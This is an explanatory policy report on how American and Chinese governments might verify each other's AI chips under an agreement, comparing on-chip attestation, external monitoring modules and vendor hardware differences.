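# Vendor-neutral verification of American and Chinese AI chips

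## Mixed fleets of accelerators and the problem of verifying them

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplying very large matrices, far faster than an ordinary processor can. The American companies NVIDIA and AMD sell accelerators that developed from graphics cards, and the industry still calls them graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU). The Chinese company Huawei sells the Ascend line, which it calls neural processing units (NPUs). Developers train and run the most capable AI systems in data centres with thousands, and sometimes hundreds of thousands, of these chips.

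If governments agree to limit AI development, each will want to check whether the others are keeping to the limits, a process called verification. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) start with chips because they are physical objects, and so easier to control than data or algorithms. In July 2025, they judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about the computations inside data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

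An agreement between the United States and China would have to cover chips from several American and Chinese vendors, and neither government has much reason to trust the other's suppliers. Verification could rely on security circuits that vendors build into their own chips, or on a separate device, with one openly published design, attached to every vendor's chips. No agreement in force requires such a device, and most of the work on it so far consists of proposals. Whether the device would be enough on its own depends on how data centres are built.

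### Chips, servers, racks and networks

A server holds several accelerators, along with ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and network cards. Racks, which are cabinets about two metres tall, hold the servers, and a large training run uses many racks. The accelerators working on one model constantly exchange intermediate results, so the links between them matter almost as much as the chips. Data centres use two kinds of network for this traffic. The scale-up network joins the accelerators within a server or rack so tightly that software can treat them almost as a single machine. The slower scale-out network connects the racks.

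NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, announced in 2024, is a single rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, arranged in 18 trays of four GPUs and two CPUs each. Copper cables at the back of the rack carry the scale-up traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's own interconnect, at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction per GPU. For scale-out traffic, each GPU typically has a network card running at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, one eighteenth of the NVLink rate.

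Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does a similar job with different parts. It joins 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 of Huawei's Kunpeng CPUs in sixteen racks, four of which hold only switches. The scale-up network spans these racks over optical fibre and uses a Huawei protocol called Unified Bus. An inspector who had learnt to read traffic on NVLink's copper cables would need new methods for both the fibre and the protocol.

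Engineers also distinguish north-south traffic, which passes between the data centre and the outside world, from east-west traffic, which passes between machines inside. East-west traffic is much larger in volume. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 gigabits per second as a typical speed for one link at the edge of a data centre, a quarter of what a single GPU in the NVIDIA rack has for scale-out alone. Traffic at the edge also looks much the same whoever made the chips, since nearly all of it travels over Ethernet, the common networking standard. The vendor therefore matters less to a verifier who monitors traffic further from the chip, but that verifier also sees less of the computation.

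### How mixed the fleets are

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a count by the research group Epoch AI to assess how well inspectors could track frontier AI chips. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million of these chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China, about 5.5% of the world total, and the other 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

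The 5.5% figure may understate the computing power available to Chinese companies, because some of the unknown owners may be Chinese and Chinese companies also rent computing power in data centres abroad. The breakdown also sorts chips by owner, not by maker, which matters more for verification. A chip in the Chinese total may come from Huawei or NVIDIA, and a verifier would need to deal with both, quite possibly in the same building.

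American licensing decisions affect the mix of American and Chinese chips in Chinese fleets. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US Commerce Department approved the shipment of 879,000 advanced NVIDIA and AMD chips to Chinese companies, out of more than 3.4 million requested. A House of Representatives committee released the figures on 19 November 2026, and Reuters reported them in *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. They covered NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X, so even the American part of a Chinese fleet could come from two vendors.

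Far fewer than the 879,000 approved chips seem to have reached China. The full number would have equalled more than three quarters of the stock that Epoch AI attributes to the country. Reuters reported in May that no chips had been delivered, and in July a Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few". People familiar with the matter have since told Reuters that several major Chinese internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, which would come to some tens of thousands. NVIDIA says it has now stopped shipping H200s to China.

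Accounts of the shortfall differ. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers trying to build up their own chip industry, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Chinese customs was blocking chips that Washington had licensed. Even specialists do not always distinguish approvals from deliveries. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that over 30% of the chips "sent to China" went to companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, but the committee's figures support that percentage only for approvals. Inspectors cannot treat licence data as an inventory, because hundreds of thousands of the licensed chips may never have been shipped.

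### Prover, verifier and the cheat who fears exposure

In work on verification, the verifier is the party that checks the hardware, and the prover is the party whose hardware it checks. Under a US–China agreement, each state would prove its own compliance and verify the other's, which discourages either side from demanding access it would refuse to grant.

How much the verifier needs to check depends on what kind of cheater it expects. Cryptographers used to design mainly for two cases: participants who follow the protocol, and malicious ones who may break it in any way at any time. Protecting against malicious participants takes a lot of computation and communication. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) introduced a case in between. A covert adversary may also break the protocol in any way, but it cheats only when its chance of escaping notice is high enough.

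Verification might count as good enough if a prover can expect to lose more by cheating than it gains. Suppose that undetected cheating is worth G to the prover, that exposure would mean a loss of L, and that the verifier catches cheating with probability d. On average, cheating is worthwhile only if (1 − d)G is greater than dL, or equivalently if d is below G/(G + L). If the loss would be four times the gain, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter. If the gain is a decisive lead in AI and the loss is a ninth as large, the verifier needs a 90% chance of catching it. Nobody knows G or L for a real government, though, and a state that expects to win outright before anyone can react may hardly fear exposure at all.

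A verifier can use sampling to catch a covert adversary. Suppose the prover keeps a record of everything its chips do and falsifies a fraction p of the entries. A verifier who checks k entries at random finds at least one false entry with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing misreporting in 0.1% of records. The formula does not depend on the total number of records, so a huge data centre needs no more checks than a small one. But if only 0.01% of the records are false, the same chance of detection requires about 32,000 checks.

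The formula assumes that a false record, once checked, is plainly false. In practice, a mismatch might come from cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or a fault in the checking software. Cankaya discusses this problem in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* (2026). Deterrence weakens if the prover can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, and the agreement soon collapses if the verifier treats every bug as a treaty violation. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand until both sides know its usual false alarms and their causes. This seems right, but deterrence then depends on somebody doing this tedious work for every type of chip.

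### What a neutral system has to provide

Sampling is also useless if the records are incomplete. The prover owns the building, employs the staff and controls the machines, so its own logs are weak evidence. The verifier needs evidence that comes from the actual hardware, that the prover could not alter on the way, and that covers all the work the machines did.

The prover needs secrecy because the traffic in a data centre contains customers' messages and the weights of models that were expensive to train, and it may contain military work. Harack and colleagues call the resulting conflict the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political challenge for some agreements. The usual technical answer is a commitment made with a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short string. Nobody can work back from the string to the record or, in practice, find a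 second record with the same string. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system in which the verifier receives only signed hashes, while the prover keeps the data. The prover cannot later substitute a more innocent-looking record, because its hash would not match. To check the record, the parties rerun the workload on computers that each side trusts and compare the results under controlled and confidential conditions.

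A neutral system must also require equally strong evidence for the same claim about a chip, whether the chip comes from NVIDIA, AMD, Google or Huawei. The cables and connectors can differ. If the evidence requirements are unequal, the state whose chips face the weaker test has more room to cheat, and the other state has a good reason not to sign an agreement. Older chips make this harder because some have no security features. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that methods outside the chip might cover these, but they leave open whether such methods can cover every case.

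### On the chip or outside it

One design puts the checking inside the accelerator. An on-die security block is a circuit that holds secret keys, checks the chip's firmware and signs statements about the chip, called attestations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an updatable mechanism, flexHEG, that chipmakers would add to AI chips. It would act as a trusted third party between states and could enforce rules as well as report on compliance. Hardware inside the chip is close to the computation and hard to bypass. But trusting it requires trusting the company that designed it, the factory that made it and whoever holds the chip's keys. Beijing would have to trust a circuit from NVIDIA and Washington one from Huawei. Inspecting the chip may not resolve this. Ilhan and others, in a 2026 survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues, concluded that no single technique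 for checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

The alternative is an external module, a separate device on the accelerator, the server or a network link. One published design could in principle serve every vendor, and operators could add it to existing data centres. But somebody has to build the module, and both sides have to trust it. Cankaya and colleagues try to solve this with a gateway for north-south links in which passive optical splitters let each side watch the signals that the other side's equipment sends, so that no single processor needs the trust of both. The gateway has not yet been demonstrated in hardware. A device at the edge of the data centre records what goes in and what comes out, but not the computation itself. Its designers acknowledge that it does not directly stop a secret workload from running, though it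 makes the results hard to smuggle out. It also depends on guards or cameras to make sure that no other cable leaves the building. The regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider technically sufficient combines both approaches with inspectors, cameras and the option of cutting the power.

### Chips that nobody declares

Neither approach can detect an accelerator that the verifier doesn't know about, because a module checks only the machines it is attached to and the verifier must know a chip exists to query its security block. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore separate the monitoring of declared chips from two other tasks, tracking new chips as they leave the factory and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computing. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of NVIDIA's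 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The batches of H200s that Reuters described, about 10,000 per company, are close to that limit. Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, had located the facilities that house 15% of the chips it counted.

Other tools are better suited to finding undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programmes, records from companies that supply data centres, and checks on building design, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency makes at nuclear sites, which could reveal a hidden room full of servers. These tools would still be needed alongside a good verification module. The module might increase the need for them, because a state that cannot cheat on its declared chips has more reason to hide others.

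### US–China talks in late November 2026

The two governments are talking about AI safety, but their public statements do not show them discussing checks on each other's chips. During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said afterwards (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit in Washington in September, they added a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said that the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In mid-November, it was still not publicly known who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks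 Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither account mentions verification, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the military commitment would work. Washington tightened its chip export rules again the week of the meeting. The leaders are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

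Researchers have gone further than the governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, examines past cooperation for lessons and discusses how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into concrete, checkable claims. It discusses three complementary ways to check them, oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and considers how the two countries might conduct verification research that both would trust. The researchers write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that any arrangement acceptable to both sides will need more research, testing, and talks with public authorities and the companies that run the hardware.

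## Security blocks on the chip and the vendor each state must trust

Many accelerators can already sign statements about themselves, called attestations. Cloud customers who don't trust the cloud company with secret data use these to rely on the chipmaker instead. A state inspecting a rival's data centres may have to distrust both the cloud company and the chipmaker. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers the case where chip designers, factories, cloud companies and users all collude against the verifier on a government's orders. Several computer security experts told its researchers that this differs from the threats they usually plan for.

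### From the factory to the verifier's check

Attestation starts at the factory, where the chipmaker gives each chip a unique secret, s. Huawei, for instance, writes root keys into its Kunpeng CPUs with electronic fuses, which can be set only once. Many chips then derive a signing key, k, by a standard method called DICE, which combines s with a hash of f, the first firmware the chip loads. Roughly, k = F(s, H(f)), where H is the hash function and F is a one-way function. If someone changes that firmware, the chip gets a different key and can no longer sign under its old identity. But the vendor, or a factory working for it, could keep a copy of s. Anyone with that copy could compute k on an ordinary computer and sign reports as that chip, even while the chip is switched off or doing other work.

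A signature from an unknown key does not show that it came from a genuine chip, so the vendor also issues a certificate stating that the key belongs to one. NVIDIA runs its own certificate system for its devices, and it supports only its own certificates for the separate root-of-trust chips that accompany some of its products. A dishonest vendor could certify a key that is not in any chip, or declare a real chip's certificate invalid. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a live service that verifiers can use to check whether a device's certificate is still valid. If a government forced the company to report a valid certificate as invalid, a compliant data centre would fail its inspection.

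Each time the chip starts, it hashes its firmware before running it. These hashes are called measurements. Secure boot is stricter and blocks any firmware that lacks the vendor's signature. Both protect against outsiders' code but not against the vendor, which can sign a special version for one customer or government. Firmware also takes part in measuring itself, so malicious firmware might hide its own changes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors may have to take a chip apart and scan the memory that holds its first start-up code.

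To get a report, the verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it together with the measurements, so an old report cannot pass for a new one. In the NVIDIA forum post *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer says that on Hopper GPUs the driver passes the request to a processor inside the GPU, which returns the signed measurements. A vendor could build a circuit that returns a stored list of approved hashes, with a valid signature, whatever firmware is running.

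Finally, the verifier checks the signature and certificates and compares the measurements with reference values, which are hashes of approved firmware. The vendor supplies these reference values too. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* describes the public service where NVIDIA lists them for GPU drivers, GPU start-up firmware, network cards and switches. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* traces the signatures on the files containing these values to NVIDIA's own root certificate. If NVIDIA approved a compromised version, every honest verifier would accept it.

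Running the check on one's own computers removes only part of the dependence on the vendor. Intel offers a local verifier for NVIDIA GPUs that does not use NVIDIA's online attestation service, but it still gets the reference values and the certificate status from NVIDIA. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that the prover and the verifier create the reference values together by simulating a compliant start-up on equipment that protects the prover's secrets. This would protect against false reference values, but not against copied keys or a circuit that gives false reports.

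### What a passed check proves

Passing attestation proves rather little about a chip. NVIDIA describes GPU attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. The results in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* include an overall pass or fail and the status of the driver and start-up firmware. These measurements do not identify training runs or models, which an agreement to limit AI development would cover.

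Other software can extend the attestation to the workload. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were developing ways to record how a model was trained. In EQTY Lab's approach, the hardware keys of the CPU and GPU sign both a record of the software loaded at the start and a temporary key, which signs all the code and data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can check what ran.

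The scheme doesn't require a developer to use the recording software for every job, so a state could present flawless records of its permitted training runs and make no records of forbidden ones. One remedy in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is for each chip to count the records it produces, in storage that can only count upwards, so that the verifier would notice a missing record. The chip would also have to run the recording firmware at all times. This demands much more than an occasional attestation, and it would again depend on secure boot and on whoever signs the firmware.

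### What the four vendors' chips can attest today

NVIDIA has the most fully documented system. Confidential computing shields data from a machine's owner while the chip processes it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) says that NVIDIA's GPUs first supported it in the Hopper generation, which includes the H200s that Washington has licensed for China. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described an early release that worked only within a single server. The technology has since been deployed on the newer Blackwell GPUs. Google Cloud describes a private AI service that combines these GPUs with Intel's CPU security and Google's Titan security chips, so its customers rely on three American companies.

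For the MI355X, AMD lists secure boot, a DICE identity and attestation that verifies the GPU's authenticity. For Helios, its rack-scale system, AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* advertises a hardware root of trust and "continuous attestation at every layer". An inspector can't learn from this sales material what the signed reports contain. The MI355X is also newer than the MI325X, which Washington has licensed for China.

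Google's TPUs also have attestation, but Google designed it for services it runs itself. Starting with Trillium, the sixth generation, Google extended its security hardware to TPUs for Private AI Compute, a service that processes users' personal data in the cloud. Only attested workloads run on the service's trusted machines, which also check one another before exchanging data. Sources disagree on whether the TPU workloads also depend on AMD hardware. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that AMD hardware encrypts memory and isolates it from the host for both CPU and TPU workloads, while Google's own brief says that Google hardware protects the TPU workloads.

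For Huawei's Ascend chips, the best public evidence is a research prototype. In *GuardAIn*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues modified the firmware of an Ascend 910A, an older relative of the 910C used in Huawei's large clusters. Their design requires no trust in the host computer, whereas NVIDIA's needs a trusted environment on the CPU. It also attests to the sequence of tasks that make up an AI model before the chip runs them, so that a malicious host cannot add an instruction to copy out the data. This attestation would be more useful to a verifier than a hash of the firmware. The prototype slowed inference by 0.91% on a small language model and by 0.028% on a much larger one. But the design assumes the chip itself is trustworthy, and the analysis excludes attacks through side channels such as power use. Huawei's Kunpeng documents describe roots of trust in products on sale, but these are in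 the CPU and the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that manages the server, not in the Ascend chip.

### American and Chinese verifiers in a mixed fleet

The table compares whom the two governments' verifiers would have to trust for each vendor's chips. It assumes that Huawei turns its Ascend prototype into a product.

| Chip | Whose word the check rests on | US verifier | Chinese verifier |
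|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPU | NVIDIA, plus Intel or AMD for the host CPU | Relies on American companies | Relies on companies under US law |
| AMD GPU | AMD, plus the maker of the host CPU if its security features are involved | Relies on American companies | Relies on companies under US law |
| Google TPU | Google, and by one account AMD | Relies on American companies | Relies on the company whose data centre it is inspecting |
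| Huawei NPU | Huawei | Relies on a company under Chinese law | Relies on a Chinese company |

In every row, a verifier must rely on a company from the other side. How much this matters depends on who owns the data centre. Suppose that American inspectors visit a Chinese site with both H200s and Ascend chips. For the H200s, they can rely on an American vendor, and their main worry is that the operator has tampered with the hardware. For the Ascend chips, the vendor and the operator answer to the same government and could produce a false report without having to defeat the chip's security, so a state that wanted to cheat would run its forbidden work on those chips.

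Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would be worse off. They would probably find no Huawei chips there, and every attestation would depend on a company that Washington can compel. Beijing is therefore unlikely to agree to on-die verification, because it would give the United States good evidence about part of China's fleet while giving China hardly any evidence it had reason to believe about America's.

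### The H20 dispute

China's government has also raised concerns about the security of American chips used in China. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had made for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and said that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence with the summons. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors that would allow remote access or control. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they also had no kill switches or spyware.

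American proposals gave the suspicion some basis. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, described ways to confirm that an exported chip was not in China and to make a chip slow down or stop when its licence ran out. It added that AI chips from NVIDIA, AMD and others already had many of the features needed. These ideas for future policy do not show that the H20 contained any such mechanism. But the paper also cites a real precedent, the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which was supposed to improve security and had a built-in backdoor for government officials.

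NVIDIA could not easily have proved its denial. An attestation would have shown that an H20 was running firmware NVIDIA had approved, but the suspicion was about NVIDIA itself and what Washington might make it approve. Huawei would have the same problem if American inspectors accused it of designing the Ascend to report falsely. NVIDIA's denial did not settle the H20 case, even though the case involved ordinary sales and no treaty was at stake.

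### The case for looking inside the chip

On-die verification still has a big advantage because firmware inside the chip can read the code and data directly. Devices outside the chip have to infer what it is doing from its traffic or power use, and a cheat can exploit the gaps in that inference. According to Petrie and Aarne, an NVIDIA GPU reportedly has between 10 and 40 small general-purpose processors on the die, and some of them power a system processor with full access to the GPU, including its memory controllers. The parts needed for detailed monitoring may therefore already be on the chip.

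A circuit inside the chip has a larger advantage over a network tap when accelerators encrypt the data they exchange. The tap records only unreadable traffic unless the operator hands over the keys, but the circuit can examine the data before the chip encrypts it.

Signals are also harder to alter when they never leave the chip. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* explains that an attacker can get round a separate root-of-trust chip by tampering with the relatively slow connection that carries firmware across the circuit board, and so feed the processor the wrong firmware. This no longer works if the root of trust is inside the processor. Petrie and Aarne add that when the monitoring circuit is on the same die as the accelerator, a factory cannot quietly divert some of the accelerators before anyone attaches the monitor.

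Chips could also identify each other, which would be useful because a report from a single accelerator reveals little about a large training run. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest encrypted links between components. These could help to establish how many accelerators are working together and to limit the number if an agreement required it.

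Security blocks might also help with accelerators that nobody has declared. If a chip needs a regularly renewed licence to run at full speed, a secret data centre would soon become useless, even if no inspector found it. But whoever issues the licences could cripple another country's chips. This is close to what the Chinese regulator accused NVIDIA of making possible, so Beijing has particular reason to refuse the feature that would do most against hidden chips.

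A trusted vendor doesn't guarantee a secure chip, either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. The prover can also attack the chips physically. One common method disturbs a chip's voltage just as secure boot checks a signature, which may make an unprotected chip accept unsigned firmware. CNAS notes that commercial security features are not usually meant to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Cameras and inspections would make such attacks riskier. A flaw in the circuit itself would be harder to deal with, because vendors usually can't repair one after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

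### Open designs and who holds the keys

One way to address distrust of vendors is to publish the design of the security block, as two open-source projects have done. Caliptra is a root of trust that companies can build into their own processors, and OpenTitan is a design for a root of trust on a separate chip. Google Cloud says it uses Caliptra for processors such as CPUs, GPUs and TPUs, and OpenTitan in the Titan chips that protect the start-up of its servers.

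If NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Huawei all adopted Caliptra, American and Chinese engineers could study the same source code, which would make a crude backdoor in the published design much harder to hide. Inspectors could also learn one system instead of four.

A subtle weakness might still go undetected. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) recall the long-standing speculation that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two public encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They think a detailed international review, with a justification for each design choice, could probably address such fears, but that sufficiently suspicious states may insist on developing a new design together.

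Even if the block's design is flawless, the finished circuit may differ from it, or may match it but not be connected to the rest of the chip as the design requires. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a root of trust could be a decoy. A genuine Caliptra block on the die could answer every query correctly while the accelerator loaded its firmware by another route. To rule this out, inspectors would have to examine how the block connects to the rest of the chip, which is proprietary, and take apart a sample of finished chips.

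An open design helps a verifier least with the keys, which stay secret. Google Cloud says its infrastructure follows Kerckhoffs' principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Four vendors using identical Caliptra blocks could still each install the secrets in their own chips, issue their own certificates and sign their own firmware. A Chinese verifier would know exactly how NVIDIA's security block worked but would still depend on NVIDIA for the secrets and firmware in it.

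States could take some of that power away from the vendors. Cryptographic systems commonly allow keys to be revoked, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that this might let states transfer the authority to approve firmware from the vendor to a verifier. The prover would then need a rival's permission to update its own chips. Petrie and Aarne's proposal can require approval from several parties, so that neither state could install new monitoring code alone. But either state could then delay an urgent security fix, unless the rules provided for emergencies. None of these measures would reveal whether someone had copied a chip's secret in the factory years before.

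If the security block's design is open, states can inspect it themselves instead of relying on the vendor's description. They would still need independent evidence about the finished chip and joint control of its keys. Governments might also ask for redundant processors, one from each side, whose outputs must match.

### How long a new security block would take to arrive

New circuits help only once they are in the chips that train leading models. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with the flexHEG mechanism built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace those without it in frontier AI development. They allow one to four years for vendors to add the changes to all leading designs. The other 2.7 to 3.9 years run from the launch of a new generation until the old one is no longer useful at the frontier, based on Epoch AI's data on NVIDIA's installed chips.

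If manufacturers began serious work in December 2026, the change would be complete between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne call their estimate of the design time rough, and expect replacement to take longer if growth in installed computing power slows. Data on NVIDIA chips may also be a poor guide to replacement in China, where export controls and limited supply give companies reasons to keep old accelerators running. Some older chips would remain after this period, and an agreement that covered smaller training runs would have to deal with them for longer.

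Firmware updates would be much faster and could reach accelerators already in use. Petrie and Aarne think that vendors might be able to modify the firmware of existing chips so that the chips need occasional authorisation to keep operating, and that auditors could make each renewal conditional on evidence of compliance. But a chip with secure boot accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. American inspectors would therefore need Huawei to sign the code that monitors Huawei's chips, and Chinese inspectors would need NVIDIA to do the same for its own.

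## Differences in boards, racks and management interfaces

An external module would not need Huawei or NVIDIA to sign its firmware, but it would still have to fit inside their servers or connect to them, and measure something useful there. H200s, MI325Xs and Ascends sit on different boards and exchange data over different links. Server management software also varies, even between manufacturers that use the same GPU.

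### Cards, modules and trays

The most familiar format is the PCIe card, which plugs into a standard server slot. Slots limit a card's power and cooling, and connecting many cards directly to each other is awkward. Most accelerators for large training runs are therefore flat modules that bolt onto a shared baseboard, usually eight to a board. NVIDIA calls its modules SXM and controls the design of the socket. It offers boards with eight SXM modules for its Blackwell, Blackwell Ultra and Rubin generations.

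The open alternative is the OCP Accelerator Module (OAM), from the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body that publishes designs for data centre hardware. Its *OCP Accelerator Module Design Specification v1.5* (2022) covers both the module and a matching baseboard, so accelerators from different companies can use the same board. AMD uses the format for its Instinct GPUs, Intel for its Gaudi accelerators and the Chinese company Biren for its BR100. Zhao, Jin and colleagues, engineers at Facebook, Microsoft and China's Baidu, wrote the first version of the standard, *OCP Accelerator Module Design Specification v1.0*.

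AMD's modules and Intel's Gaudi modules share a socket, but their links are incompatible. AMD's modules exchange data over Infinity Fabric, AMD's own protocol, while Gaudi modules use Ethernet. A device between the module and the baseboard might fit both, but it would have to decode both protocols at very high speed.

The same GPU board can be installed in quite different servers. Supermicro sells NVIDIA's eight-GPU B300 board in an air-cooled server about 36 centimetres high and in a liquid-cooled one half that height. The liquid-cooled server leaves less room for an extra device and moves less air past it.

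NVIDIA's racks also change quickly. The Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB200 NVL72, is now in production and also has 72 GPUs. NVIDIA lists 3 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth for each GPU, up from 1.8 in the GB200, counting both directions. Scale-out bandwidth has grown faster. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a tray with eight 800-gigabit ports for four GPUs, or 1,600 gigabits per second for each GPU, up from 400 in the GB200. In each direction, NVLink was 18 times as fast as the scale-out connection in the GB200 and is about 7.5 times as fast in the Vera Rubin. A device that monitors the scale-out network might therefore see a larger share of the traffic between GPUs, but it would have to process four times as much data.

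Cooling has also changed. According to NVIDIA, fans cool the network and storage parts in the GB200 tray. GIGABYTE's Vera Rubin tray cools everything with liquid, so a module with an ordinary heat sink could work in the older tray but overheat in the newer one.

Google puts four TPUs on a liquid-cooled board and connects them to thousands of others over its own inter-chip links. Huawei's usual Ascend server has eight NPUs, and the CloudMatrix 384 combines 48 servers of that size. The Ascend chips have built-in Ethernet ports for scale-out traffic, so there is no separate network card for a verifier to replace.

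| Hardware | Board format | Cooling | Scale-up link | Scale-out link | Management controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B300 server | Eight SXM modules on a baseboard | Air or liquid | NVLink, 1.8 TB/s per GPU | Eight integrated NVIDIA adapters, up to 800 Gb/s each | One on the baseboard, plus the server's BMC |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | Trays of four GPUs and two CPUs | Liquid | NVLink, 3 TB/s per GPU | InfiniBand or Ethernet, 1,600 Gb/s per GPU | BMC, with its own 1 Gb/s network port |
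| AMD Instinct server | Eight OAM modules on a baseboard | Air or liquid | Infinity Fabric | Network cards in the server | One on the baseboard, plus the server's BMC |
| Google TPU (Ironwood) | Four chips on a board | Liquid | Google's inter-chip interconnect | Google's data centre network | Google's own; few public details |
| Huawei Ascend | Eight NPUs per server | Air or liquid, depending on the model | Huawei's HCCS in single servers, Unified Bus in CloudMatrix | Ethernet ports built into the NPU | Huawei's iBMC |
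| PCIe card | Standard slot | Usually the server's fans | None, or a bridge between nearby cards | Network cards in the server | A small controller on the card, plus the server's BMC |

The four vendors each use a different scale-up link. Their server management interfaces have more in common, so a universal module could most easily start with those interfaces.

### What the management standards do

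Cloud companies have a milder version of the inspector's problem, because they also run hardware from many suppliers. In *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, Blocker, Bodner and other engineers from NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google write that each new GPU design takes a lot of work to bring into service because GPU management isn't standardised. They propose a minimum set of protocols that every accelerator should support, most of them from DMTF, an industry body for management standards.

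An outside computer uses Redfish, a protocol that works like a web service, to request data about the server from the BMC or send the BMC commands. Inside the server, MCTP carries messages between components, and DMTF's *MCTP and PLDM Enhacements for OCP Use Cases* compares its role to that of TCP/IP on the internet. PLDM defines the content of many of these messages, such as temperature requests and firmware updates. SPDM handles attestation.

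Suppose an inspector wants the temperature of one GPU on a PCIe card. The inspector's computer sends a Redfish request to the BMC. The BMC finds the card's MCTP address, sends the card a PLDM request for the sensor's value, and returns that value in its Redfish reply. A baseboard with eight GPUs adds a step because its own management controller collects the readings and passes them to the server's BMC.

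A prover could change the number at any of these steps. The proposal by Blocker and colleagues requires signatures on firmware measurements but not on temperature or power readings. SPDM signatures stop a dishonest BMC from inventing firmware measurements, but not from forwarding the verifier's request to a genuine chip in another building and returning that chip's answer.

### Versions and private extensions

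Vendors that support the same standard can use different versions of it. Blocker and colleagues ask for SPDM 1.2.1 or later in their overview, but in their detailed requirements they accept version 1.1 and only recommend 1.2. NVIDIA uses 1.1 in its NVLink 6 switch chip and in several generations of network hardware, from the ConnectX-7 to the ConnectX-9.

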